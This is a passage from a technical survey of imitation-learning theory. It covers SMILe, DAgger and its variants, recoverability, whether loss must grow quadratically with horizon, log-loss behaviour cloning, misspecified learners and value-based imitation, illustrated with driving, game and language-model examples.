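SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning) produces a single policy for all steps. At first, the expert chooses every action. In each round, the learner trains a new classifier on the states that the current mixture visits, with the expert's labels. The new classifier takes over a small, fixed fraction α of the expert's remaining probability of choosing the action, so after n rounds the expert still chooses with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. At the end, the learner removes the expert and rescales the classifiers' probabilities to add up to one. The resulting policy uses these probabilities to pick a classifier at random at every step.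 The classifier from round n has a probability proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so the most likely pick is always the first classifier, which is the behaviour-cloned policy that SMILe was meant to improve on. SMILe guarantees a loss nearly linear in H for some class of problems, but this requires α of order 1/H² and a number of rounds of order H² log H.

### DAgger

A year later, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, replaced both with a simpler procedure, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation):

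1. Record some of the expert's trajectories and train a policy on them.
2. Run the current policy and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the data collected so far, and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for N rounds, and keep the policy that does best in validation.

The expert's answers go into the data set but do not steer the car. In one variant, the expert also takes some of the actions in step 2, with a probability that decreases each round.

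The analysis treats this as a problem in online learning. In each round, a learner picks a policy and then incurs a loss, which may differ from round to round. Its average regret, γ_N, is its average loss over N rounds minus the average loss of the best single policy in hindsight. A learner is no-regret if γ_N goes to zero as N grows.

Let Lᵢ(π) be the error of policy π in the states that the i-th policy, πᵢ, visits. By the definition of regret,

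(1/N) Σ Lᵢ(πᵢ) = ε_N + γ_N

where ε_N is the average error of the best single policy in hindsight. Each term on the left is the error of a policy in its *own* states, which behaviour cloning can't control. The average of these errors is ε_N + γ_N, so at least one policy in the sequence does as well as that. It need not be the last one, although Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, writes that taking the last is often good enough in practice.

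Training on all the data so far means choosing the policy that would have done best across all earlier rounds. In online learning, this rule is called Follow-the-Leader, and its regret vanishes if the loss is strongly convex. Classification error is not strongly convex, so Ross and colleagues assume a convex loss that is never smaller than the classification error. They acknowledge that this makes their result a weaker kind of reduction than Syed and Schapire's, because an ordinary classification algorithm is no longer enough.

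ε_N also differs from the ε of behaviour cloning. It covers the states that any of the policies visited, including the poor early ones, and the expert's action may be harder to predict in these states. According to Bagnell, either the pooled data become too hard to fit or one of the policies imitates the expert well.

### When asking the expert helps

A low error in the apprentice's own states limits how many mistakes it makes, but what a mistake costs depends on the task. Ross and colleagues measure this with a number that they call u and later authors usually call μ, the recoverability constant. It is the largest amount of expected reward that a single wrong action can cost, in any state, if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The bound is then

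J(π_E) − J(π_A) ≤ μ · H · (the apprentice's error in its own states)

The proof reverses the hybrid policies that Rajaraman and colleagues used for behaviour cloning, so that the apprentice acts first and the expert finishes. Neighbouring hybrids still differ in one decision, but that decision is now made in a state the apprentice reached, and the expert then recovers as well as it can. Their performance therefore differs by at most μ times the probability that the apprentice makes a mistake at that step.

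For the car in the ditch, μ is 100, because a swerve at the first step loses the whole trip even if the expert drives from then on. Now suppose that turning left immediately returns the car to the road. The expert would turn left, so μ is 1. But the expert has never been in the ditch, the recordings contain no left turns, and the cloned apprentice stays in the ditch until the end of the trip. It disagrees with the expert in 0.1% of the states the expert visits and in 4.9% of the states it visits itself. Multiplying 4.9% by μH = 100 gives exactly its loss of 4.9. Once the expert has labelled the ditch, each of the apprentice's visits there lasts one step, even if it still swerves at every glare.

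| The ditch | μ | Loss after behaviour cloning | Loss once the apprentice acts like the expert in the ditch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing gets the car out | 100 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| A left turn gets the car out | 1 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| The car rolls back by itself | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

So asking the expert helps only in the middle case, because in the first the learner can't learn anything useful about the ditch, and in the last it doesn't need to learn anything. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) shows more generally that in tasks like the first, where μ grows in proportion to the horizon, a small classification error in a single state can lead to a loss that grows with the square of the horizon, even if the learner can ask the expert. For continuous actions such as steering angles, *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) scales the loss allowed for a wrong action by how wrong it is, so a slight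 misjudgement of the angle doesn't count as a full mistake.

The number of rounds needed also depends on μ. With unlimited data in each round, a number of rounds roughly proportional to μH is enough to reduce the contribution of regret to a constant. With a few trajectories per round, the general proof requires on the order of μ²H² rounds.

### Karts and Mario

In their 2011 experiments, Ross and colleagues stopped after 20 rounds. One task was to steer a kart in *Super Tux Kart*, a racing game, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere. When it does, the game puts it back in the middle of the track. A linear controller set the steering five times a second, based on the colours of a screen image shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. In each round, a human player supplied the correct steering for each of about 1,000 images, which covered one lap.

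The cloned controller did not improve with more data, because the human's laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. Bagnell puts its rate at three to four falls per lap. The controller trained with SMILe still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds, partly because it chooses at random and sometimes picks a bad action. The one trained with DAgger almost never fell after 5 rounds and never after 15. DAgger used the same kind of linear controller, so the cloned controller can't have failed because a linear rule was too simple for the track. Overfitting doesn't explain the failure either, since the cloned controller's error on held-out images was close to its training error.

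In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The apprentice saw only 27,152 features of the screen and recent actions, and four linear classifiers decided which of four buttons to press. Each round supplied 5,000 examples, and the score was the average distance Mario covered in randomly generated stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. Behaviour cloning stagnated again, and Mario often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so the recordings contained no examples of what to do when standing directly against one.

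DAgger reached an average distance of 2,980. The average was 3,030 when the expert took half of the actions in the second round, a quarter in the third, and so on. Ross and colleagues suggest that without this help, the early rounds fill up with examples of Mario stuck in one place. The car with the left-turn exit would have the same problem. Of 100 trips by the cloned apprentice, about ten end in the ditch, and the expert would have to answer "turn left" about 480 times.

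They also tried handwriting recognition, where the program reads a word letter by letter and uses the previous letter as a clue. Accuracy was 82% without the clue, 83.6% after training with correct previous letters, and 85.5% with DAgger. The gain is small, but the earlier prediction is only a small part of the input, which also includes an image of the current letter.

*Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) separates the effect of *which* states the expert labels from the effect of collecting more labels, which none of the experiments above fully does. In it, a robot learned to retrieve objects by imitating a teacher. Behaviour cloning, with 26,373 labels on the teacher's own states, scored 66.7% on a test set of 511 scenes. DAgger, with the same number of labels on states that the learner had reached, scored 87.8%. With 111,555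 labels, behaviour cloning reached only 78.8%, against 90.7% for DAgger. Most of DAgger's gain came in the first round. Later rounds added about two points each, which is within the margin of error.

### What it costs the expert

A car has to drive into a ditch before an expert can label that state, which is more acceptable in a game than on a road. The expert must then judge states that it would never have entered. A planning program can do this indefinitely, but people find it hard. Spencer and colleagues point out that a person who labels a running system has to give quick commands without feeling their effect. Sharing the controls doesn't solve this, according to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), because constant switching between the policy and the person makes the system oscillate. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that the number of labels is also a burden.

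Several variants therefore require less from the expert. In HG-DAgger, the expert watches, takes over when the policy enters an unsafe state, and hands control back once it is safe. This task is more natural, but the expert must now decide when the policy needs help. The method in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) lets the policy finish each episode alone, then sends the expert only the states that differ enough from those already in the data.

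Expert recordings alone are sometimes enough to keep mistakes from compounding. If the apprentice visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does, its error in its own states is at most C times ε, its error in the expert's states. Spencer and colleagues then bound the loss of plain behaviour cloning by CμεH. If the apprentice can end up in a ditch that the expert never enters, C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. An expert who occasionally drifts onto the verge and steers back is therefore a better teacher, in this respect, than one who never leaves the lane. Pomerleau supplied the missing recoveries by shifting the camera images and calculating the steering corrections.

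DAgger may also bring little improvement for the effort. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026) compared three kinds of algorithmic expert and found that DAgger gave meaningful gains mainly with the expert that had full information. The gains were marginal with the other two, and training with one of them took more than twice as long.

### Better guarantees for fewer questions

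DAgger treats every disagreement with the expert as equally bad. AggreVaTe, from *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2014), instead scores each action by the loss that would follow if the apprentice took it and the expert then carried on. Swerving beside a cliff therefore counts as worse than swerving beside a meadow, and even a crude estimate of the loss can help. However, the expert must estimate future loss or demonstrate how it would carry on, rather than just name an action.

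A more basic difficulty is that the no-regret learner DAgger relies on may not exist. Li and Zhang (2022), in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, constructed a task in which any learner that picks one of the candidate policies in each round, even at random, has a total regret proportional to the number of rounds. Its average regret never vanishes, so DAgger's argument fails for plain classification error. They address this by allowing mixtures that draw a candidate afresh at every step. The loss is then linear in the mixture's weights, so standard online methods apply. Their most efficient algorithm reaches an average regret of η using on the order of 1/η rounds and 1/η² labels. They also show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm of this type can achieve the stronger goal of keeping up with the best candidate for each round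 separately.

The value of interaction depends on whether cost is measured per trajectory or per state. If it is measured per labelled trajectory, interaction may bring no gain, as Foster and colleagues found. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, measure it per labelled state. In each round of their variant of DAgger, the apprentice completes an episode and the expert labels one randomly chosen state from it. If the expert is deterministic and one of B candidate policies, the value gap after N labels is at most of order μH · log(B)/N. For the same money, behaviour cloning has a guarantee of order RH · log(B)/(CN), where R is the largest total reward and C is now the price of an interactive label divided by that of a recorded one. Interaction therefore has the better guarantee when C is well below R/μ. For the car that a left turn can rescue, R/μ is 100, so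 an interactive label could be worth buying at dozens of times the price of a recorded one. For the car that nothing can rescue, R/μ is 1, so an interactive label would have to cost well below the price of a recorded one for interaction to have the better guarantee.

In four simulated control tasks with 1,000 steps each, the interactive learner matched or beat behaviour cloning on several tasks with half as many labels, though it gained less on the easier ones. Li and Zhang illustrate the problem with starting without any recordings using an agent that walks along the edge of a cliff, where a wrong step is fatal. Now and then the agent moves onto a safe slope, where a wrong step takes it to a rest area that it must learn how to leave. The expert never visits the rest area, so behaviour cloning can't learn the way out. A purely interactive learner keeps falling off the cliff before it has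 seen much of the edge. Combining recordings of the edge with a few questions about the rest area solves the task with far less expert effort than either source alone. The learner needs enough recordings before it starts asking questions. In a simulation with 200 states along the edge, 800 recorded steps gave the combined method a clear advantage, but with only 200 it still had to learn the edge by falling off.

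## Must the loss grow with the square of the task's length?

Ross and Bagnell's bound, εH², depends on the classification error ε, so the number of recordings an apprentice needs depends on how quickly ε falls as recordings accumulate. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite set Π of |Π| candidate policies that includes the expert's own. With probability at least 1 − δ, a candidate that fits all n recorded trajectories has an error of order log(|Π|/δ)/n. Multiplying by H² gives a value gap of order H² · log(|Π|/δ)/n, so a task twice as long seems to need four times as many recordings for the same gap.

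Foster and colleagues point out that neither step of this argument can be improved on its own, but the two steps can't both be at their worst for the same apprentice. An error of ε leads to a loss of εH² only if the apprentice makes one early mistake in each of many trips. After n recordings, ε can still be as high as log(|Π|/δ)/n only if the mistakes all fall in a few rare trips, where the apprentice is wrong at every step.

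In Ross and Bagnell's three-state example, every trip starts in s₀, where the apprentice takes the wrong action on a small fraction of trips. Rajaraman and colleagues note that a single recording shows the right action there, after which behaviour cloning loses nothing. The example proves that a policy with error ε can lose εH², but not that a learner with n recordings must end up with such a policy.

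### Counting trips instead of steps

The bunching suggests counting trips rather than steps. Let p be the fraction of the expert's trips on which the apprentice would disagree with the expert at least once, and let R be the largest total reward a trip can bring. The value gap is at most pR, by the argument behind the shorter proof of Syed and Schapire's bound.

A candidate that disagrees on a fraction p of trips fits all n recordings with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). By the union bound, the probability that any candidate with p above log(|Π|/δ)/n fits them all is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every deterministic candidate that fits all the recordings satisfies

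J(π_E) − J(π_A) ≤ R · log(|Π|/δ)/n

With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, R is at most H, and the bound grows linearly with the length of the task. If the only reward is 1 for success at the end, R is 1 and the bound does not depend on the length. Foster and colleagues give this result up to a constant factor and believe it is new, although behaviour cloning that counts mistakes had been used for decades.

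This argument assumes a deterministic expert, deterministic candidates, and a learner that finds a candidate that makes no mistakes on the recordings. Their main result drops the last two assumptions, and a variant also covers stochastic experts.

### The logarithmic loss

Instead of counting mistakes, the learner can minimise the logarithmic loss (log loss), which is the sum of

log(1/πₜ(a | s))

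over all recorded states and actions. A policy pays nothing for an action it was certain of, 0.69 for one it gave a probability of one half, and 4.6 for one it gave a probability of 1%. Engineers already train most neural-network classifiers this way.

The dynamics terms in a trajectory's log-probability are the same for every candidate policy, so the policy with the lowest log loss also makes the recorded trajectories most probable. That policy gives a maximum-likelihood estimate of the expert's distribution over whole trajectories, and the learner can compute it without knowing the dynamics.

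The squared Hellinger distance measures how far the estimate is from the truth. For two distributions P and Q over trajectories τ, it is

D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(τ) − √Q(τ))²

D² is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no trajectory in common. The apprentice that swerves at glare produces the same trajectories as the expert on the 90.5% of trips without glare, and entirely different ones on the other 9.5%. Each distribution contributes 0.095 to the sum, so D² is 0.19.

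With probability at least 1 − δ, a standard theorem on maximum likelihood bounds the distance between the learned and the true distribution by 2 · log(|Π|/δ)/n. The horizon doesn't appear in the bound because each recording, however long, is one draw from one distribution.

### From trajectories to value

Foster and colleagues turn this distance into a value gap using ρ, a measure of disagreement between two policies. If one policy drives and the other also selects an action in every state the first reaches, ρ is the probability that their actions differ at least once during the trip. For deterministic policies, ρ is the fraction p from above.

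The probability that the two policies agree throughout is the same whichever one drives. Until the first disagreement, both choose the same actions, so the car passes through the same states with the same probabilities. Formally, the probability of agreement is a sum of products in which both policies appear in the same way, so swapping them doesn't change it. The older analysis measured errors step by step in the expert's states and needed an extra factor of H to cover the apprentice's states, whereas ρ applies to both without that factor.

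The value gap is at most R · ρ, since the apprentice earns as much as the expert on trajectories where they agree throughout. A deterministic expert never produces a trajectory containing an action it would not choose, so P(τ) is zero for every such trajectory. The terms for these trajectories in the squared Hellinger distance D² therefore add up to ρ, the probability that the apprentice departs from the expert's choices, which means ρ is at most D².

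Foster and colleagues take a detour through another distance and prove only that ρ is at most 4D². Their published bound for a deterministic expert is

J(π_E) − J(π_A) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ)/n

The direct argument improves the factor from 8 to 2, but using the squared Hellinger distance matters more than the constant. This distance shrinks like 1/n. A similar bound in terms of total variation distance is trivial to prove, but that distance generally shrinks only like 1/√n.

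For a task with R = H = 100, a million candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and a tolerated value gap of 1, the published bound is 8 · 100 · log(40,000,000), or about 14,000 trajectories. The smaller constant reduces this to about 3,400, and if all the candidates are deterministic, counting trips directly reduces it to about 1,700. The older argument, with its extra factor of H, gives about 168,000.

A gap of 1 is 1% of the largest possible reward here. The same 14,000 trajectories guarantee a loss of at most 1% whether the task has 10 steps or 10,000, as long as the number of candidates stays the same.

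Log loss may also lead to a smaller drop in reward than a count of mistakes when training stops short of the best candidate. Foster and colleagues show that a leftover error of ε_opt can lower the learner's reward by RH · ε_opt if it counts mistakes, but only by about R · ε_opt if it uses log loss. Part of this difference comes from the units, because they average the mistakes over the steps of a trajectory but add up the log loss. If both are totals per trajectory, neither bound has the extra factor of H.

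### One policy for all steps, or one for each

This is consistent with the older proofs that a quadratic loss is sometimes unavoidable, because the horizon can still enter through |Π|, the number of candidate policies. That number need not grow with H when one policy serves every step, or when the policies for different steps share their parameters, as in most neural networks. But if the learner chooses a separate policy for each of 100 steps from a million candidates, there are a million to the power of 100 combinations. The logarithm of |Π| is then 100 times as large, and the published bound requires 1.1 million trajectories instead of 14,000.

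The glare example shows the same effect. Suppose a classifier swerves at glare until it has seen the expert drive straight through it once. After 100 recorded trips, the expected loss is below 0.001 with a single classifier for all steps, but 4.4 with a separate classifier for each step, only slightly below the original 4.9. With separate classifiers, it takes about 3,900 trips to reduce the loss to 0.1.

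Rajaraman and colleagues worked out the limits for separate policies in tasks with a finite number of states, |S|. Their learner copies the expert in every state it has seen at a given step, so it can go wrong only in states that are missing from the recordings at that step. States that the expert visits often are rarely missing. On average, the missing states make up at most 4|S|/(9n) of the expert's visits, and multiplying by H² gives a value gap of order |S|H²/n. With ten states and 100 steps, about 44,000 recordings are enough to bring the average gap down to 1.

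They also prove that no learner can do better by more than a constant factor. In their worst case, the expert's action restarts the process from a random state, and any other action leads to a dead end with no reward. All but two of the states are rare, each with a probability of about 1/n, so each has a good chance of being absent from the recordings at any given step. When the learner reaches a state that is missing at that step, it must guess, and a wrong guess loses all the reward for the remaining steps. Asking the expert what to do in the dead end is useless, as it was in the ditch, because no action leads out. The learner gets the most information by following the expert, which gives it the same data as a recording.

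The construction requires that the expert can choose different actions in the same state at different steps. If the expert's choice depends only on the state, seeing that choice at step 3 also shows what to do in that state at step 80. With ten states and two actions, there are then only 1,024 candidate policies, and the count of trips guarantees a gap of at most 1 after about 1,000 recordings, with 95% confidence.

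### What a simulator adds

Even with a separate policy for each step, a learner that knows the dynamics can beat the quadratic rate. Rajaraman and colleagues designed an algorithm for deterministic experts, MIMIC-MD, that splits the demonstrations into two halves. It copies the expert in every state that appears in the first half. It uses the second half to estimate how often the expert visits each state after passing through one missing from the first half. In the missing states, it chooses actions so that, under the known dynamics, its trajectories match these frequencies.

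The value gap is of order |S|H^(3/2)/n, which for 100 steps is a tenfold improvement on |S|H²/n, ignoring constants. Their lower bound was only of order |S|H/n, so it was unclear whether another algorithm could do better. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, settled the dependence on the horizon by proving that H^(3/2)/n is unavoidable with three or more states. If the expert is known to be optimal, and the task has three states and a reward only at the end, they give an algorithm whose gap is of order 1/n regardless of the horizon. Without the assumption of optimality, no algorithm can guarantee even √H/n with high probability.

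MIMIC-MD works only if the recordings cover most of the states the expert visits, which is unrealistic for camera images. In *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022), Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues replaced the list of recorded states with a score for how well the learner predicts the expert's action in a given state. They ran the cloned policy in a simulator and gave a simulated trajectory less weight once it entered unfamiliar states. The H^(3/2)/n rate then also holds for policies that are linear in a set of features. According to *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025), an algorithm called MB-TAIL reaches the optimal rate without an exact model of the dynamics, given enough data, by running trajectories in the environment.

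### Experts who act at random

The disagreement measure ρ is no use when the expert acts at random, since a perfect copy of the expert would often disagree with it. Foster and colleagues instead work directly with the Hellinger distance and obtain a bound of order

√(σ² · log(|Π|/δ)/n) + R · log(n) · log(|Π|/δ)/n

The new quantity, σ², measures how much the reward depends on the expert's random choices. Each time the expert picks an action, the expected future reward can change. To get σ², we square this change, average it over the expert's trips, and add up the averages over the steps.

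For a deterministic expert, σ² is zero, so only the fast 1/n term remains. σ² is also zero for an expert who chooses between two equally good actions by tossing a coin, the case that made the classification bounds so uninformative. If at each of 100 steps the expert takes an action worth 1 with probability 0.4 and an action worth 0 otherwise, and the choice doesn't affect later steps, σ² is 24.

In general, σ² is at most R². In the worst case for random experts, σ² is of order R² and R = H. The number of trajectories needed to keep the value gap below a fixed size is then again proportional to H², even if all steps share one policy. If no single choice can change the expected reward by more than a fixed amount, σ² and the number of trajectories grow only in proportion to H.

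The slow 1/√n rate is unavoidable. Foster and colleagues construct a task with three states, two actions and two candidate policies. On this task, any learner, interactive or not, has at least a one-in-eight chance of a value gap of order √(σ²/n). *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) gives a matching lower bound on the number of demonstrations needed by learners that can also try actions in the environment.

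This is compatible with the result of Rajaraman and colleagues that the gap is at most of order |S|H² · log(n)/n even for random experts, because their result is about the average over all the sets of recordings the expert might have produced. Their learner takes each action as often as the expert did in the recordings. It does better than the expert if chance makes a good action too common there, and worse if chance makes it too rare. These errors largely cancel in the average, but they don't cancel for a learner with only one set of recordings.

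### Limits for interactive learners

A small example shows why questions can't improve on the linear rate in general. Suppose each trip is foggy throughout with probability 1/(56n) and clear throughout otherwise. Two candidate experts behave identically in clear weather, but in fog one uses low beams and the other high beams. Each step in fog with the right beams earns 1, and every other step earns 0. In n trips, the learner has less than a 2% chance of meeting fog, so it almost always has to guess which beams to use there. A wrong guess loses the reward on all H steps of a foggy trip, so the value gap is of order H/n.

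Foster and colleagues use essentially this construction to prove that no learner, offline or interactive, can improve on the linear rate for every set of candidates. Recoverability doesn't help, since a wrong choice of beams already adds only one step's loss if the expert takes over afterwards. Knowing the dynamics doesn't help either, because the learner still can't make fog appear.

Interaction can still help with particular sets of candidates. With a separate policy for each step, the guarantee for a log-loss version of DAgger replaces R with the recoverability constant μ, which improves the guarantee a hundredfold for the car that can steer out of the ditch. Foster and colleagues also describe a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated random rule but the second is easy to learn. Behaviour cloning has to learn the complicated rule, whereas DAgger can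 get the first action wrong and learn how to correct it. In another example, one state reveals which candidate is the expert. The expert never visits that state, so neither learning from recordings nor DAgger uses it, but a learner that explores deliberately identifies the expert almost at once.

The size of Π can also make a problem look harder than it is. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) describes a family of experts whose expected future rewards all fit a simple two-dimensional model, but any set of policies containing all of these experts must be exponentially large. A bound in terms of log |Π| then requires far more data than a method that models the rewards might need.

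### Walking, shooting and closing brackets

Foster and colleagues tested the theory with neural-network experts and apprentices of the same design, so that the apprentice could in principle match the expert exactly. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's average total was at most 1 at every horizon. The theory then predicts that longer tasks are no harder, provided the policy doesn't become more complicated.

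In Walker2d, where a simulated two-legged figure learns to walk, the value gap stayed about the same as the horizon rose from 50 to 500 steps. In BeamRider, an Atari shooting game, it shrank slightly. A likely reason is that longer recordings contain more examples of what to do, which a worst-case bound can't reflect.

In a third task, small language models had to close a sequence of open brackets in the right order, and the gap grew with the number of brackets still to be written. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert's policy becoming more complex. A rough measure of complexity, based on the size of the network's weights, also grew with the length. In a lane-changing game, both the gap and the complexity measure rose only slightly. These results fit the theory, but the measure is too rough to rule out other causes.

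The tests give less support to log loss itself. In Walker2d and the lane-changing game, training with squared error worked about as well. In Walker2d, though, log loss on held-out recordings better predicted the reward the policy would earn.

Language models learn to write in the same way as the learner in the bracket task, but on a larger scale. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the dynamics append that token to the text. Training a model to predict the next token is therefore behaviour cloning with log loss. If the only reward is 1 for a correct answer, the length of the text affects the bound only through how hard the distribution is to learn. On this view, errors build up in long texts because the distribution is hard to learn, not because the model is trained to predict the next token.

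### Noisy experts and unfamiliar roads

In practice, interactive methods often beat behaviour cloning even when the apprentice has the same architecture as the expert. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The results so far compare the apprentice with the expert as recorded, including its slips. Suppose the expert takes a random action with probability η at each step, and we instead want the apprentice to do as well as the expert would without these slips.

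If one slip can ruin a trip, the recordings contain little information about the later stages of a good one. With η = 0.05 and 100 steps, about one recording in 170 contains no slip. Sriraman and colleagues prove that, once η exceeds roughly 1/H, the number of recordings needed grows exponentially with the horizon, even if the learner knows exactly how the noise works. An interactive learner avoids this by driving without the noise and asking the noisy expert about the states it reaches. The number of rounds it needs grows only polynomially with H. In their experiments on modular addition and school mathematics problems, the interactive method did far better than cloning when the expert was noisy and about as well when it wasn't.

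The horizon-free guarantee can also hold when the dynamics change, if the apprentice may stop. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) give the learner full recordings of the expert in one environment but only the states the expert visits in another, as in dashcam footage without the steering commands. The apprentice follows one policy that fits the recordings and stops as soon as any of a small group of equally well-fitting policies would act differently. For deterministic policies, how often it stops in the original environment and the share of the maximum cost it adds before stopping in the new one are both at most of order √(log |Π|/n), whatever the horizon.

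Continuous actions are a more serious limitation, because a learned steering angle almost never equals the expert's exactly. If only identical actions count as agreement, there is a disagreement on every trip. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) cites work showing that neither a count of mistakes nor log loss is enough to imitate a deterministic expert with continuous actions when the dynamics are also deterministic. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) proves that when no candidate policy matches the expert, log-loss cloning can magnify the mismatch by a factor that grows with the horizon H, even with unlimited data.

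## What if the learner cannot match the expert exactly?

The horizon-free guarantee for log-loss cloning requires the expert's policy to be among the learner's candidate policies, and in practice it often isn't. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) give several reasons in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*. A human driver can read hand signals at a junction that a car's sensors miss. A humanoid robot has different proportions from the person it copies, and wear makes even two robots of the same model behave differently. In such cases the problem is misspecified. More recordings can bring the learner closer to its best candidate policy, but they can't close the gap between that policy and the expert's.

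Continuous actions also rule out an exact match, so what matters there is how quickly tiny differences grow.

### How log loss magnifies a mismatch

The squared Hellinger distance D² between the expert's trajectories and the best candidate's measures the unavoidable mismatch. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* examines how many times larger a learner's squared distance from the expert is. The value gap is at most R times D, so a D² that is 100 times larger can mean losing ten times as much reward.

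Suppose a trip has 100 steps and the driver takes the left or right lane at each step. In clear weather, the expert chooses by tossing a fair coin at each step. One trip in a hundred is foggy throughout, and then the expert always keeps left. Candidate A matches the expert in clear weather, but in fog it takes the left lane with a probability of 1%. Candidate B matches the expert in fog, but in clear weather it takes the left lane 64% of the time. A trip earns a reward of 1 if at most 57 steps are in the left lane and 0 otherwise, so the expert earns 0.92 on average.

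| Candidate | Extra log loss per trip | D² from the expert | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (wrong in fog) | 4.6 | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| B (wrong in clear weather) | 4.0 | 1.26 | 0.09 |

With enough recordings, log-loss cloning picks B because B has the lower log loss. On a foggy trip, A incurs an extra log loss of 4.6 at each of 100 steps, or 460 in total. If one trip in a hundred is foggy, that averages 4.6 per trip. D² counts the whole trip only once, and B's D² is 63 times A's. If trips had 10 steps, cloning would still pick B, but B's D² would be only 9.5 times A's.

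In general the factor is of order H · log W, where W is the largest ratio between the expert's probability for an action and a candidate's (100 in this example). If a candidate gives zero probability to any recorded action, its log loss is infinite and the learner discards it, no matter how good it is otherwise. With limited data, an unlucky sample can make the factor larger still. Training on several separate parts of the data and choosing among the results removes most of that risk.

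A method from statistics, the ρ-estimator, reduces the factor to a constant that doesn't depend on H. It compares candidates in pairs, and each recorded trajectory adds a score between −1 and 1, depending on which of the two makes it more probable. A foggy trip subtracts at most 1 from A's total, while a typical clear trip adds about 0.77, so A wins easily. The number of recordings needed is of the same order as for log loss when the expert is among the candidates.

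The obstacle is computation. The learner must find the candidate that does best in its worst comparison with another, and the scores involve products of probabilities over whole trajectories, so the problem no longer splits into a sum over steps. Even for a simple kind of language model, in which the next token's probability depends on a weighted sum of fixed features, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a constant factor if learning parities from noisy data is hard. Learning such parities is a standard problem in cryptography. This result does not rule out a factor such as √H. With only two possible tokens, learning K tokens at a time lowers the factor to order H/K, but the computing time rises steeply with K.

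Asking the expert questions does not automatically fix the problem either. Ross and Bagnell's Forward algorithm, which trains the policy for each step in turn, can also face a factor of order H, even with unlimited answers. However, in the task that proves this, the best candidate's D² is only 2⁻ᴴ. For 100 steps, even a hundredfold increase would be far too small to notice. It is not known whether other interactive methods avoid the factor.

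If the expert is a model, it can supply the probabilities it gave to its recorded actions, which are easier to obtain than new answers. Mixing these into each candidate's probabilities during training removes the dependence on W, but not on H.

### Practising from the right states

A misspecified learner has to make some mistakes, so it needs to find out which ones are serious. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that this requires acting in the environment, but not further contact with the expert.

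One approach is to assume that the true reward belongs to a known class and alternate between two steps. The first step picks the reward in that class under which the expert most outperforms the learner, and the second uses reinforcement learning to improve the learner's policy under that reward. To avoid searching the whole task, the learner starts its practice runs from states in the expert's demonstrations. When the expert's policy is among those the learner can choose, this can exponentially reduce the practice needed.

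Under misspecification, the states recorded in the expert's demonstrations may be poor places to start the learner. A robot may be able to complete a backflip from the halfway point but unable to get there by itself. Another robot may bring a peg close to a hole but lack the sense of touch to insert it as a person would.

Espinosa-Dice and colleagues prove that practice from the expert's states still keeps errors from compounding quadratically if a condition they call reward-agnostic policy completeness holds. Roughly, for any reward in the class, the learner's candidate policies must come close to the best possible local improvement in the states where practice starts. They also prove that adding starting states that the best achievable policy would visit helps. Nobody knows that policy in advance, so they suggest taking states from other data, such as mediocre robot runs. In their experiments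 on continuous control and locomotion, such data improved performance when it better covered the states that the best achievable policy visits.

Another method works without the completeness condition if the dynamics are known. It runs a tournament among all the candidates to find the one whose visits to states and actions are closest to the expert's. For discounted tasks, its value gap is at most 3/(1 − γ) times the smallest achievable distance, plus a sampling error. This proves that the recordings contain enough information, but comparing all the candidates is impractical when the learner is a neural network. For this kind of learner, more practice in a simulator is more useful than more of the expert's time.

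### Learning what actions are worth

An expert's policy can be complicated for reasons that have nothing to do with reward. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* therefore does not require the learner to be able to represent that policy. It instead assumes that the learner has a set of candidate value functions that includes Q_E, where Q_E(s, a) is the expected reward from taking action a in state s and then following the expert's policy.

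An expert's policy can be far more complex than its value function, Q_E. In the paper's family of experts with a two-dimensional value model, the learner sees a string of n bits, and a hidden rule turns the string into a 0 or a 1, which the expert takes as its first action. The learner needs the rule to copy the expert exactly, and there are so many possible rules that log₂ |Π| is at least 2ⁿ − n − 1, which is over a million for n = 20. But Q_E is the same for every rule. Its first-step value is 1/2 for either digit and 0 for a third action, which leads to failure. Always choosing 0 is optimal, so the example concerns what a learner must represent, not how hard it is to act well.

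The paper's algorithm, OVI (On-Policy Value-Based Imitation), needs an interactive expert. It handles the steps of the task in order, and for each step h it does the following:

1. Run the policies already learned for the earlier steps, and ask the expert what it would do in the states reached at step h.
2. Among the candidate value functions, find the one under which the expert's answers are worth the most compared with the learner's current actions.
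3. Multiply the learner's probability for each action by e^(ηQ), where Q is the value of the action under that function and η is a small constant, and rescale the probabilities to add up to one.
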